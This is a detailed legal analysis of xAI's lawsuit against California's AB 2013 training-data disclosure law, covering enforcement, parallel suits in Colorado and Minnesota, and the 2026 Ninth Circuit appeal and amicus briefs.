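Some commentators were more concerned with what could happen on appeal than with Judge Bernal's decision. Simpson (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, analyzed the case in *xAI v. Bonta*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Simpson warns that the case could set a precedent that "invalidates or, at the very least, defangs" transparency laws across the country, and sees disclosure as central to AI regulation at a time when the political will for other measures seems to be fading.

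California's win in March was a trial judge's order, which does not bind other judges. A published Ninth Circuit decision would bind the federal trial courts in nine western states. Courts elsewhere would not have to follow it, so it would have national effect only if they found its reasoning persuasive or the Supreme Court took up the issue.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (2026) has a more alarming title than its sources support. Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told the publication he expected courts to lean towards California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences would be severe if California lost. Both want California to win and have reason to stress the danger of an xAI victory, so their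 doubts about xAI's chances are more credible.

Transformer also says that intermediate scrutiny gives companies a stronger basis to sue, even if they eventually lose. This point is less dramatic and follows more directly from the March order. Rashkovich worries that repeated requests for injunctions will make laws go in and out of force unpredictably. That did not happen in March, since AB 2013 stayed in force throughout. But the state now has to defend the law with evidence about what consumers learn, which costs more than arguing that a disclosure is factual and reasonable.

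The case could "defang" a law without any court striking it down. For example, an attorney general who wants to avoid a risky trial can accept very general summaries, which leave companies with less to sue over but also give the public less information.

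## The argument that courts are becoming the regulator

In "When Courts Become the Regulator" (23 March 2026, reprinted by Mondaq three days later), Jason Loring of Jones Walker drew a broader lesson from the March ruling than most commentators did, arguing that litigation is setting the outer limits of what AI transparency laws can require. If xAI eventually wins on trade secrets or free speech, legislators across the country will have to write narrower laws.

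Much of the article is about California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, although its headline emphasizes courts. Loring describes a "governance ecosystem" whose parts reinforce each other. AB 2013 requires companies to create a public record about their data, a new AI program in Bonta's office gives the state staff who can evaluate that record, and investigations let the state act on what they find. This process doesn't require a judge unless a company resists.

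### What the March ruling settled

The best evidence for Loring's headline is that the legislature neither defined "high-level summary" nor told any agency to define it. Someone eventually has to decide whether a one-paragraph summary is enough, and if the attorney general doesn't, a judge probably will. Judge Bernal faced several such questions, including whether the summary must cover all the data used in a system's development or only the training data.

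The judge left that question for later, though. He rejected the vagueness claim without saying how detailed a summary must be, so a developer who read the order would still not know how much to write. Popular AI reports that he also paused the case in his court during the appeal, so he will not see more evidence soon.

The legislature created all of the duties, including the twelve topics and the reach back to 2022. If xAI had won its injunction, the court would have suspended those duties for xAI without replacing them. A regulator can replace a bad rule with a better one, but a court hearing a constitutional challenge can usually only stop the state from enforcing it.

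Federal judges also don't have the last word on what AB 2013 means. California's courts do, and they could reject a federal judge's reading of "high-level summary". Federal courts can decide what the Constitution forbids, so Loring's phrase about outer limits describes their role better than his headline does. But the March order did not set an outer limit, since Judge Bernal did not find that any part of AB 2013 exceeded one.

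For now, the first summaries companies published are the working standard, as PYMNTS predicted. Loring treats those from OpenAI and Anthropic as compliant, although he cites no court or official who has said so. He also warns that being prepared means more than "assembling a general description", then uses the same two companies to show that compliance is achievable. But OpenAI's summary is itself a general description, so a client would get two different answers from the article about how much to write.

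### How California could enforce AB 2013

AB 2013 has no penalty clause and "provides no compliance mechanism", according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). It can still be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general, because breaking another statute can count as one. According to Popular AI, an Assembly committee named this as a likely means of enforcement while the bill was before the legislature.

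The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. It would be trivial for a company of xAI's size if one missing summary is one violation, but it could be large if each day or each Californian user counts separately. AB 2013 doesn't address this. The attorney general could also ask for an order to publish a proper summary, which would probably worry xAI more than the fine.

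Loring writes that enforcement is at the attorney general's discretion. But district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek the same penalties, and private parties can sue if a violation cost them money or property. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* warned businesses that AB 2013 might therefore lead to more private litigation over AI.

Private plaintiffs would have trouble showing a loss. An illustrator who suspects that Grok was trained on her drawings has not lost money from the missing summary, even if the training itself harmed her. A paying subscriber has a better case, because she could say she would not have paid for Grok if xAI had disclosed that its data included personal information. But she could recover only what she paid, and perhaps get an order requiring disclosure. Someone who uses the free version has paid nothing to recover. Loring is therefore mostly right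 in practice, because the attorney general is the enforcer that companies have most reason to fear.

The law is in force, but Loring is less accurate when he says that it is "being actively enforced". Bonta had issued no guidance when Sokhansanj wrote in January, and on 30 November Popular AI still described an enforcement action as something a developer "could face".

Bonta has reasons to wait before bringing a case under AB 2013. He would have to tell a judge how much detail the law requires, and xAI could quote his answer in its own lawsuit. A demanding answer would support xAI's complaint about trade secrets, while a lenient one would make it hard to prosecute anybody.

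If he did sue, probably in state court, the judge would have to decide questions that Judge Bernal avoided, such as whether answers like Anthropic's "billions of tokens" and "may include" are good enough. A judge who ruled on these points would act much more like a regulator than any judge has so far in xAI's case.

### The attorney general's staff and money

The state planned for very little enforcement. The governor's budget for 2025–26 proposed one position and $340,000 for AB 2013, and $329,000 a year after that, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The same budget included about $1.3 billion and 6,185 positions for the state's Department of Justice, which Bonta runs.

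The legislature had assumed AB 2013 would cost the state nothing. When the department later asked for money for this and several other laws, the legislature's budget analysts noticed the mismatch. The department attributed the mismatch to timing, and the analysts did not object.

The $340,000 was to come from a fund of penalties from earlier consumer-protection cases, which the committee expected to end the year with $361.8 million, so a lack of money doesn't explain why the request was so small. One person could read the published summaries and write to companies that had left out a topic. Checking whether a summary is true would take far more work, since someone would have to inspect the data or question the engineers. The department can move other lawyers onto a case, but the budget suggests that it expected to monitor web pages rather than audit datasets.

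In 2025 the legislature considered a much bigger measure, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 69. It would have required the attorney general to build a program of AI expertise with legal and technical staff, and to report on its work every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025), the attorney general's department estimated that it would need 28 positions, with $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, and said it could not carry out the bill without new money. Two other committees had approved the bill with no votes against it, but it stalled when a committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters.

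Bonta went ahead with his own program. In February 2026 he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program and "beefing up" his office's in-house expertise (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). This is the program in Loring's article. The estimates for SB 69, which failed, give a rough idea of what a serious version would cost, but they don't show what Bonta has spent.

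The investigation in Loring's account is also real, but it has little to do with AB 2013. In January, Bonta's office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter about non-consensual sexual images that Grok had produced. The letter concerned Grok's output, which a summary of its training data would not have revealed. Loring acknowledges that the investigation is a separate proceeding. He still needs an example of the three activities working together, such as an investigator who reads a summary, finds it implausible and demands the records behind it. Until that happens, California has three separate activities in one office rather than the system he describes.

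### xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota

xAI later asked federal courts to stop Colorado and Minnesota from enforcing AI laws. Neither law is much like AB 2013, since Colorado's regulated AI systems used in important decisions and Minnesota's bans a type of image tool. But the two lawsuits also test the thesis, because they show how much difference the judges made.

| | California: AB 2013 | Colorado: AI Act | Minnesota: "nudification" ban |
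|---|---|---|---|
| Date of xAI's suit | 29 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Main legal claims | Taking, compelled speech, vagueness | Free speech, interstate commerce, due process, equal protection | Free speech |
| Result in the trial court | Injunction denied because xAI had not shown it would probably win | Agreed pause in enforcement, with no ruling on the law | Injunction denied because of delay and lack of irreparable harm |
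| Change to the law since | None | The legislature replaced it | None |

### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They also had to publish information about how they evaluated their systems and reduced bias, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had probably discriminated. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that the penalty was $20,000 per violation.

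xAI wanted the court to declare the act unconstitutional and stop the state from enforcing it against the company. It argued that the act would make developers promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It objected in particular to an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

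The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The same day, all three parties, including Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* describes this as an order "blocking the state" from enforcing the act. The order had that effect, but Colorado had agreed to it. The judge reasoned that a pause would save everyone the cost of litigating and would not harm xAI or anyone outside the case. He did not consider whether the act was constitutional.

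Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) lists the lawsuit among the causes, along with pressure from industry, but state officials had wanted changes for nearly two years. In its complaint, xAI (2026) quoted Weiser as saying in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic". A working group set up by Polis had delivered a draft before xAI sued, and legislators had little time left, because their session ended in mid-May and the old act would have taken effect on 30 June. The suit probably made it harder for them to do nothing again, but the content of the new law came from the working group and the legislature.

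The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is much narrower. It drops the duty to manage the risk of discrimination and mainly requires that people be told when an automated system has influenced a decision about them. Developers must describe the categories of training data they used, as far as they know them, but only to the businesses that use their systems, whereas AB 2013 requires disclosure to the public.

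Colorado's legislature also required its attorney general to adopt rules, by the day the law takes effect, on what companies must tell people after a decision goes against them. In most cases he must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues. California's legislature did not require Bonta to write rules for AB 2013. If it had, developers could have asked him what a high-level summary must include, and xAI's vagueness claim would have been weaker.

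The agreed pause is better evidence for Loring than the repeal, because it also covers the replacement law. Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI had not made that request by 16 November, according to the case docket. The order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules under the old act or its replacement, so xAI may still have plenty of time. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the 28 days from the new law instead and expected the request by 11 June. Read literally, the order could stop Colorado from enforcing the new law until well into 2027. The judge signed the order, with the state's consent, before legislators had introduced that law.

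### Minnesota

Minnesota's law bans AI tools that create realistic nude images from ordinary pictures of people. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, and it allows penalties of $500,000 for each violation, 200 times the maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law. xAI claimed that the ban violates the First Amendment because it is far too broad. As one example, the company said an AI-generated picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers could count as a violation, according to Gizmodo.

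Judge Donovan Frank never reached that argument. xAI sued nearly three months after the law was enacted and five days before it was to take effect on 1 August. Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. In the September ruling, he wrote that xAI would have acted faster if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest "steeply" favoured the state.

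xAI had waited much longer in California, where it sued fifteen months after the governor signed AB 2013. Judge Bernal turned it down because of the weakness of its case and not because of the delay. A judge who took Frank's approach could have rejected the California motion without discussing commercial speech or trade secrets at all, and lawyers would have learned nothing about disclosure laws from it.

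xAI appealed on 4 September, the day it lost, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. The appeals court for Minnesota, the Eighth Circuit, had already shown in February that it takes delay seriously. It upheld the refusal of an injunction to a state legislator who had waited 16 months to seek one against a ban on political deepfakes, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

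Minnesota's ban seems to have changed xAI's product without a court's help. The company told Judge Frank that it would have "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's image editing once the law took effect. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before Judge Frank ruled in September. The ban is clear and carries a huge penalty, and it has had more effect than AB 2013, which relies on one undefined phrase and one borrowed phrase.

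Minnesota's legislators may still have written a bad law. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the ban isn't limited to images made without consent and could cover people who edit photos of themselves. He adds that legislators ignored the Minnesota Supreme Court's explanation, in a case about sharing intimate images without consent, of how such a law can survive strict scrutiny. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposes the final one. A regulator could have issued guidance on whether the sumo picture is legal, but Judge Frank could decide the motion without answering that question.

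## The appeal, from March to December 2026

xAI appealed on 17 March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law. The two sides filed their main briefs in May and July, outside groups added theirs in July, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard argument in Pasadena on 18 November. Popular AI reported no decision as of 28 November, and no news of one had appeared by early December.

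The appeal (No. 26-1591) concerns only Judge Bernal's refusal to grant an injunction. The appeal judges decide legal questions for themselves, including which First Amendment test applies, but they normally work from the evidence the trial judge had. xAI therefore could not use the appeal to fill the gaps Judge Bernal had found in its evidence, and its best chance was to show that he had applied the wrong law.

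### xAI's new emphasis on free speech

In January, xAI put its property claim first and spent about three pages on free speech. In its opening brief of 14 May, it wrote much more about speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which answers the brief point by point, cites its free-speech arguments at pages 22 to 33. xAI kept its trade-secret and vagueness claims and called the March decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026) in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

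xAI devotes most of the new material to disputing the finding that training-data summaries are commercial speech. It argues that the category covers only speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", and that a summary doesn't propose one. The phrase comes from *United Foods* (2001), a Supreme Court case about mushroom growers who had to pay for advertising. But the Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way, and xAI left out "usually". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology noticed the omission in the opening brief. xAI had also left the word out in March, in its Supreme Court brief supporting PhRMA's challenge to *Stolfi*. The omission matters because the Ninth Circuit already treats some disclosures as commercial speech even though they don't propose a sale.

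xAI also argues that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries and would rather not. The judges in *Stolfi* had answered this in a footnote, observing that courts often treat product disclosures as commercial speech even when they hurt the seller. That seems right, since a state has little reason to require disclosures that companies already want to make.

xAI's attempt to distinguish *Stolfi* is more substantial. Oregon's manufacturers report to an agency, while AI developers must address the public directly, a difference that the *Stolfi* majority itself considered important. But this only gets xAI to strict scrutiny as a starting point, which Judge Bernal had already accepted. Whether a company sends a fact to an agency or posts it online has little bearing on whether the fact is commercial.

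xAI's arguments to the two courts are in some tension. In the Ninth Circuit, it argues that Judge Bernal was wrong to rely on *Stolfi*. It told the Supreme Court that he "felt bound" by *Stolfi*'s definition of commercial speech, and used its own defeat to show how much damage *Stolfi* could do. xAI can make both arguments, but the second makes it harder to say that *Stolfi* has little to do with AB 2013.

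### The attack on intermediate scrutiny

xAI's brief to the Supreme Court has a more radical argument about the choice of test. The company says that the justices have used *Central Hudson* only for laws that restrict commercial speech, never for laws that compel it, and calls the Ninth Circuit's approach a "category error". It would also limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, perhaps along with long-established health and safety warnings. If xAI is right about both tests, neither can apply to AB 2013, and only strict scrutiny is left. Its January motion had cited neither.

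A Ninth Circuit panel could hardly accept this argument, because in the 2019 case about warnings on sugary drinks, the court considered heightened scrutiny under *Central Hudson* for a disclosure that did not qualify for *Zauderer*. xAI's most direct quotation comes from another appeals court's 2003 decision on mandatory fees for pork producers, which the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds. The argument is really meant for the Supreme Court, which can change the rules.

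It would also have the odd result that a state could restrict what a company says in an advertisement under intermediate scrutiny, but would have to satisfy strict scrutiny to make the company add a fact to its website. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court regarded disclosure as the milder measure. xAI answers that courts should compare a compelled statement with a ban on the same statement. It thinks a court would apply strict scrutiny if Oregon forbade drug companies to explain their prices to the public, and so should do the same when Oregon demands the explanation.

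This is a good test, but its result for AB 2013 is mixed. If California banned developers from describing their training data in research papers, courts would surely apply strict scrutiny. A ban on describing the data on a page that offers the model to customers would look more like a regulation of advertising. The summaries AB 2013 requires are closer to the second case, at least for models that people can still use.

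xAI has a stronger objection to the way *Central Hudson* works once a court applies it to disclosures. Under *Stolfi*, the usefulness of information to buyers helps make a disclosure commercial speech. The same usefulness then supplies the state's interest, and publishing the information obviously serves that interest. xAI asks how such a law could ever fail. It quotes Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who warned about this circularity in a 2014 appeals court case on country-of-origin labels for meat. The *Stolfi* majority accepted that consumer curiosity is not enough, but xAI sees no difference between curiosity and a wish for information that might affect a purchase.

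But xAI overstated what Judge Bernal decided in the March order when it told the justices he thought a consumer's theoretical use of dataset information was enough for California to pass the test. He had left that question open, so he took the worry about circularity more seriously than xAI implied.

### Trade secrets after the ruling

Judge Bernal rejected the property claim mainly because xAI had described the AI industry rather than its own datasets. Three weeks later, in the Supreme Court brief, xAI cited its "unique datasets" and said its "unique combination of training data" made its models stand out. That was more than it had alleged before, but xAI still did not name a source, a cleaning method or a particular combination of data, and a statement in a brief about Oregon's drug prices is not evidence in the California case.

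The brief improves xAI's legal theory. One objection to calling AB 2013 an outright taking was that the law would destroy a secret without transferring it to anyone. In response, xAI cites *Armstrong* (1960), in which the Supreme Court ordered compensation for businesses whose liens, or claims on property for unpaid bills, the government had made worthless. *Armstrong* is not a perfect match, because the government had taken over the unfinished boats that the liens covered, while California would gain only a public web page.

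xAI also reinterprets *Monsanto*, the pesticide case. The Court discussed several factors there, but xAI argues that Monsanto's expectation of secrecy decided the matter by itself, which makes the decision a per se ruling in all but name. It borrows this idea from Judge Bruce Selya, who wrote separately in the 2002 tobacco-ingredients case. One judge's separate opinion from another circuit does not bind anyone, and the Ninth Circuit treated *Monsanto* differently in *Stolfi*. In any case, xAI cannot use either theory until it identifies a secret that California would make it publish.

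### California's answer

California filed its answer on 15 July. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta argued that facts that help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech". California has a good argument that the summaries are commercial speech, but "classic" is an exaggeration. The classic example is an advertisement, and the *Stolfi* majority, whose reasoning California needs, admitted that the traditional tests did not fit disclosures well.

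The state appears to have changed its position on which test applies. PPC Land reported that California asked Judge Bernal to apply *Central Hudson*. By July, according to Transformer, it wanted "rational basis" review, which in this context means *Zauderer*. The state had good reason to switch, since Judge Bernal had found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under *Central Hudson*, and the state would need much less evidence under *Zauderer*.

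California probably kept intermediate scrutiny, the stricter test, as a fallback. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state as saying that the law advanced "an important governmental interest", which sounds more like intermediate scrutiny than *Zauderer*. Appeals courts generally let the winning side defend a ruling on other grounds, so the state's earlier request shouldn't prevent the judges from considering *Zauderer*. xAI could still point out that the state accepted the stricter test when it expected to pass.

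California changed its trade-secret argument less, because Judge Bernal had accepted the main point. The state argued that AB 2013 requires high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a secret it would have to reveal. The first claim also constrains the state somewhat, because xAI could quote Bonta's brief against him if he later demanded the names of private data sources.

### Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology

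Outside groups supporting California had to file by 22 July. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology had 18 organisations and 10 individuals as co-signers, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Association of Voice Actors, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Their main comparison is to an ingredient label. A food company has to list what is in its product, but it can keep the recipe secret and praise the product as much as it likes. They argue that AB 2013 similarly requires developers to disclose what went into a model, but not to hand over the data itself or the source code. They add that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing, and that xAI can't accept the comparison for one claim and reject it for the other.

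The comparison with ingredient labels works well on the speech claim, because ingredients and training data are both facts about a product. It is less helpful on how much the public learns, because a label names each ingredient, while OpenAI's summary gives only broad categories of data and mentions outside suppliers without naming them.

The co-signers want the court to apply *Zauderer* because AB 2013 compels speech rather than restricting it. They concede that *Central Hudson* would apply if the disclosures did not meet *Zauderer*'s conditions, but they think the disclosures clearly meet them. They consider the disclosures factual because they are literally true unless a developer makes a mistake. Laws have failed this condition when the state dictated a misleading warning, but AI developers write their own summaries and can add any explanation they think a reader needs.

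xAI repeated its complaint that California was trying to correct "biased" models. The co-signers reply that bias in this field is usually a technical fault, as in a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would predict weekend traffic badly.

Much of the brief addresses who benefits from disclosure, the question Judge Bernal left open. The co-signers concentrate on professional buyers. A hospital may need to know about patient data, an investment adviser has to worry about inside information in a model's training data, and a company could face copyright claims. They note that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to cover some customers' legal costs in intellectual property disputes. Those promises are some of the better evidence that buyers care about training data. But xAI could reply that a contract covering a buyer's losses may be worth more to the buyer than a general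 summary of the data.

The evidence on child safety is weaker. The co-signers cite a count of 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up 26,362 percent from the previous year (which implies about 13 that year). The problem is serious, but a count of what people made with AI tools does not show that a summary of training data would have helped anyone prevent the videos. A developer that had unknowingly copied such material would not mention it in its summary.

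Finally, the co-signers argue that the law imposes little burden. xAI called the burden "economically devastating" in its complaint, yet it has already published a disclosure and kept operating. The co-signers also say that developers already publish this kind of information in model cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, citing Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston looked for a collection period in that card and found none. Writing a summary probably costs little, but developers do not already publish everything the law requires.

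The co-signers asked the judges to uphold Judge Bernal's refusal of an injunction and also to rule that AB 2013 survives under *Zauderer*. The second ruling would replace his reasoning, and California does not need it to win the appeal.

### The Knight Institute

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, a press release about its own brief, urges the court to uphold the decision on the First Amendment claim only. It makes no request about the trade-secret and vagueness claims.

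The Knight Institute thinks governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about products and services, but it would still limit the burden such laws can place on speech. According to its summary of the case, AB 2013 meets this standard because it serves the state's interest in informing users and "does not appear to impose an undue burden" on xAI's speech. The word "appear" leaves open the possibility that xAI could show an undue burden with better evidence.

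That check is worth having because a state could demand so many reports from a company it disliked that the company spoke less freely, even if every required statement was factual. Under the Knight Institute's approach, a court could still block such a law, while an ordinary product disclosure would survive without expert testimony about how consumers use it. The approach is close to *Zauderer*, which also forbids undue burdens. The Institute's defence of the law is notable because the organisation is devoted to free speech and the law compels speech.

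### AI researchers and intellectual-property scholars

CAIDP filed jointly with a group of AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Stuart Russell. They defended the law on testing and safety grounds. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. Undisclosed data can include personal information, illegal material and test questions, a problem called "benchmark contamination".

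xAI argues that published test results are a better guide for consumers than summaries of training data. California can answer that those results are misleading when the training data included the test questions. But a summary that says "publicly available data" doesn't show whether it did.

The same gap affects an argument that CAIDP planned before it filed. CAIDP said that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned their data and why, but a developer could truthfully answer "to improve quality and safety" without saying what it had removed.

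CAIDP also expected briefs from the Center for Investigative Reporting and from intellectual-property scholars working with a clinic at New York University's law school. The scholars' subject matters because the briefs from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and the Knight Institute address free speech, not the property claim. On that claim, CAIDP objects that xAI collected personal, commercial and copyrighted material from other people and now calls it proprietary. The objection is reasonable on grounds of fairness but weak as a legal answer, because a company can have a trade secret in a collection of other people's information, as businesses do with customer lists.

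The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also joined one of the briefs and called transparency a prerequisite for "accountability, competition, and democratic oversight". Competition is an awkward benefit to cite here, since xAI's main complaint is that the law would help its competitors. California makes a safer argument when it says that the summaries inform customers and are too general to be much use to rivals.

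### Support for xAI's position

Reports on the appeal mention no outside brief for xAI. However, in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026) praised xAI's Supreme Court brief. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which often sides with businesses in court. He agrees with xAI that if Oregon's law is valid, a state can make any business reveal whatever officials think consumers might find interesting.

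Morgan adds a political argument that xAI doesn't make. He thinks legislators like disclosure laws because they can claim to have acted while companies do the work and the costs stay hidden. AB 2013 fits this description fairly well, since the legislature assumed the law would cost the state nothing and did not define its main requirement. Morgan's point is a good reason for judges to ask what a disclosure achieves, although a careless law is not necessarily unconstitutional.

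Morgan's description of Oregon's law is less reliable. He compares the law to corporate espionage and writes that manufacturers' reports go online unless an official decides that the public interest forbids it. For trade secrets, Oregon does the reverse and withholds them unless an official decides that the public interest requires disclosure. California's AB 2013 has no trade-secret exemption, so Morgan's warning applies better to California than to Oregon.

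### xAI's reply and the November hearing

xAI filed its reply on 4 September. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect for their own models, according to Popular AI. This is plausible for an unusual source but not for categories like "publicly available data", and by September xAI had itself published a partial account of its sources in Europe.

At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Johnnie Rawlinson asked what citizens may reasonably know. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question central to xAI's case. The company had told the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit and would let states make a bank reveal how many hours its junior staff work, or make a carmaker admit that a competitor's model is better.

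Ninth Circuit decisions already set some limits. The carmaker would be giving an opinion, and *X Corp.* shows that a state has much less power to compel opinions on contested subjects, though that case concerned political ones. In the climate ruling, nine days before the hearing, another panel refused to treat reports on the emissions of suppliers and customers as commercial speech. Training data disclosures are easier to defend under that ruling, since a developer chooses the data and uses it to build its own product.

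The climate ruling also shows that states can require more disclosure than xAI would like. xAI warned that a clothing brand might have to reveal how much it spends on electricity. The panel left in place a similar duty to report emissions, including those from the energy a company buys.

The text of AB 2013 gives Judge Forrest's question a more literal meaning, because the required summary is "not limited to" the twelve topics. California can say that it asks only for high-level descriptions, but that limits the detail developers must give, not the number of subjects they must cover. The state could answer the question more easily if it agreed to treat the twelve topics as a complete list, which would also weaken xAI's vagueness claim.

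Questions at a hearing are poor evidence of how judges will vote. Judges often press the side they expect to support, because they will have to explain its position in their opinion. If Judge Forrest is looking for a limit she can state in an opinion, she may be less hostile to California than her question suggests.

### What happened to *Stolfi*

California relies heavily on *Stolfi*, so xAI would benefit if the Supreme Court overturned it. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for application 25A806 in the case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that PhRMA asked on 8 January for 30 more days to file its petition and that Justice Elena Kagan agreed on 12 January. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wrote in July that a "stay application", a request to temporarily suspend the effect of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, was pending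 under that number. But PhRMA had asked only for more time, and nothing was pending under that number by July.

Even a real stay would have mattered little to xAI, because it would have affected Oregon's law, and the Ninth Circuit's published reasoning would still have bound other judges in the circuit.

PhRMA had a real chance of review, though. The Ninth Circuit decided *Stolfi* on 26 August 2025 and on 23 October refused to rehear it. PhRMA filed its petition on 20 February 2026. Oregon at first chose not to respond, which parties often do when they expect the Court to reject a petition. xAI filed its supporting brief on 26 March, and four days later the Court asked Oregon to respond. At least one justice was evidently interested, though the timing doesn't prove that xAI's brief prompted the request.

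The Court's request on 22 June for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, was a stronger sign of interest. Morgan explains that the Court makes such requests for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. He quotes an estimate that it eventually accepts 70 to 75 percent of the petitions it singles out in this way. That seems high, because the Solicitor General often advises the Court not to hear a case, and the Court usually follows that advice.

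The government's recommendation is hard to predict. The government joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April, so it has some sympathy for AI companies that object to state rules. But federal agencies also depend on compelled disclosures about food, medicines and securities, and a broad win for PhRMA could make those requirements harder to defend. No later step in the case was known by early December.

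If the justices take the Oregon case, their decision may not settle xAI's. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the first question as whether intermediate scrutiny applies to a "government reporting requirement" that aims to correct gaps in information about particular products. AB 2013 requires public disclosure, a difference that xAI emphasises in the Ninth Circuit, so the Court could rule without saying much about a law like California's. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology add that California could manage without *Stolfi*, because the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions on phone radiation and sugary drinks, both from 2019, do not depend on it.

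### What the Ninth Circuit could do

AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal, and the case before Judge Bernal is on hold. CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of 2026, which would be quick after a mid-November hearing.

The panel's easiest course would be to agree with Judge Bernal that xAI had not produced enough evidence. The case would then return to him, and both sides could gather the surveys and expert testimony that were missing in March. The climate ruling suggests that this evidence would matter. The judges in that case relied on studies of what emissions reporting had achieved, and California has offered nothing comparable about training-data summaries.

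If the panel instead applied *Zauderer*, xAI's speech claim would have little chance of success, and the company would have to rely on its property and vagueness claims. If the panel decided that the summaries were not commercial speech, strict scrutiny would apply. It could then grant the injunction or send the case back for Judge Bernal to reconsider under that test. The panel could also wait to see whether the Supreme Court takes up *Stolfi*. A delay would suit California reasonably well, since xAI would have to keep complying with AB 2013 in the meantime.

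## What the case means for other American disclosure laws

The Ninth Circuit will decide only whether California may enforce AB 2013 against xAI while the lawsuit continues, so its decision will not invalidate any other statute. The effect on other laws depends on which judges have to follow the court's reasoning, and on how closely the disclosures those laws require resemble a summary of training data.

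### Which courts would have to follow the decision

Judge Bernal's March order does not bind other judges, but it has some influence. Whitmer and Rashkovich call the lawsuit the first challenge to a transparency law as applied to the AI industry, and judges facing a new kind of case tend to look at how a colleague handled it.

A published Ninth Circuit opinion would bind later Ninth Circuit panels and federal trial judges in Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. But the panel could decide the appeal in an unpublished memorandum, which is not a precedent under the court's rules. That is most likely if the judges agree only that xAI's evidence was thin.

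New York and Illinois have both passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but their federal courts follow the Second and Seventh Circuits, not the Ninth. In 2001 the Second Circuit let Vermont require labels on light bulbs containing mercury. It applied Zauderer even though Vermont was not trying to correct misleading advertising. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois law that made shops put an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. The judges applied strict scrutiny because they thought the sticker expressed an opinion about the game. Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about xAI, the Second Circuit's precedent would therefore support a New York law that requires facts about training data, and the Seventh Circuit's would count against an Illinois law that requires a judgment.

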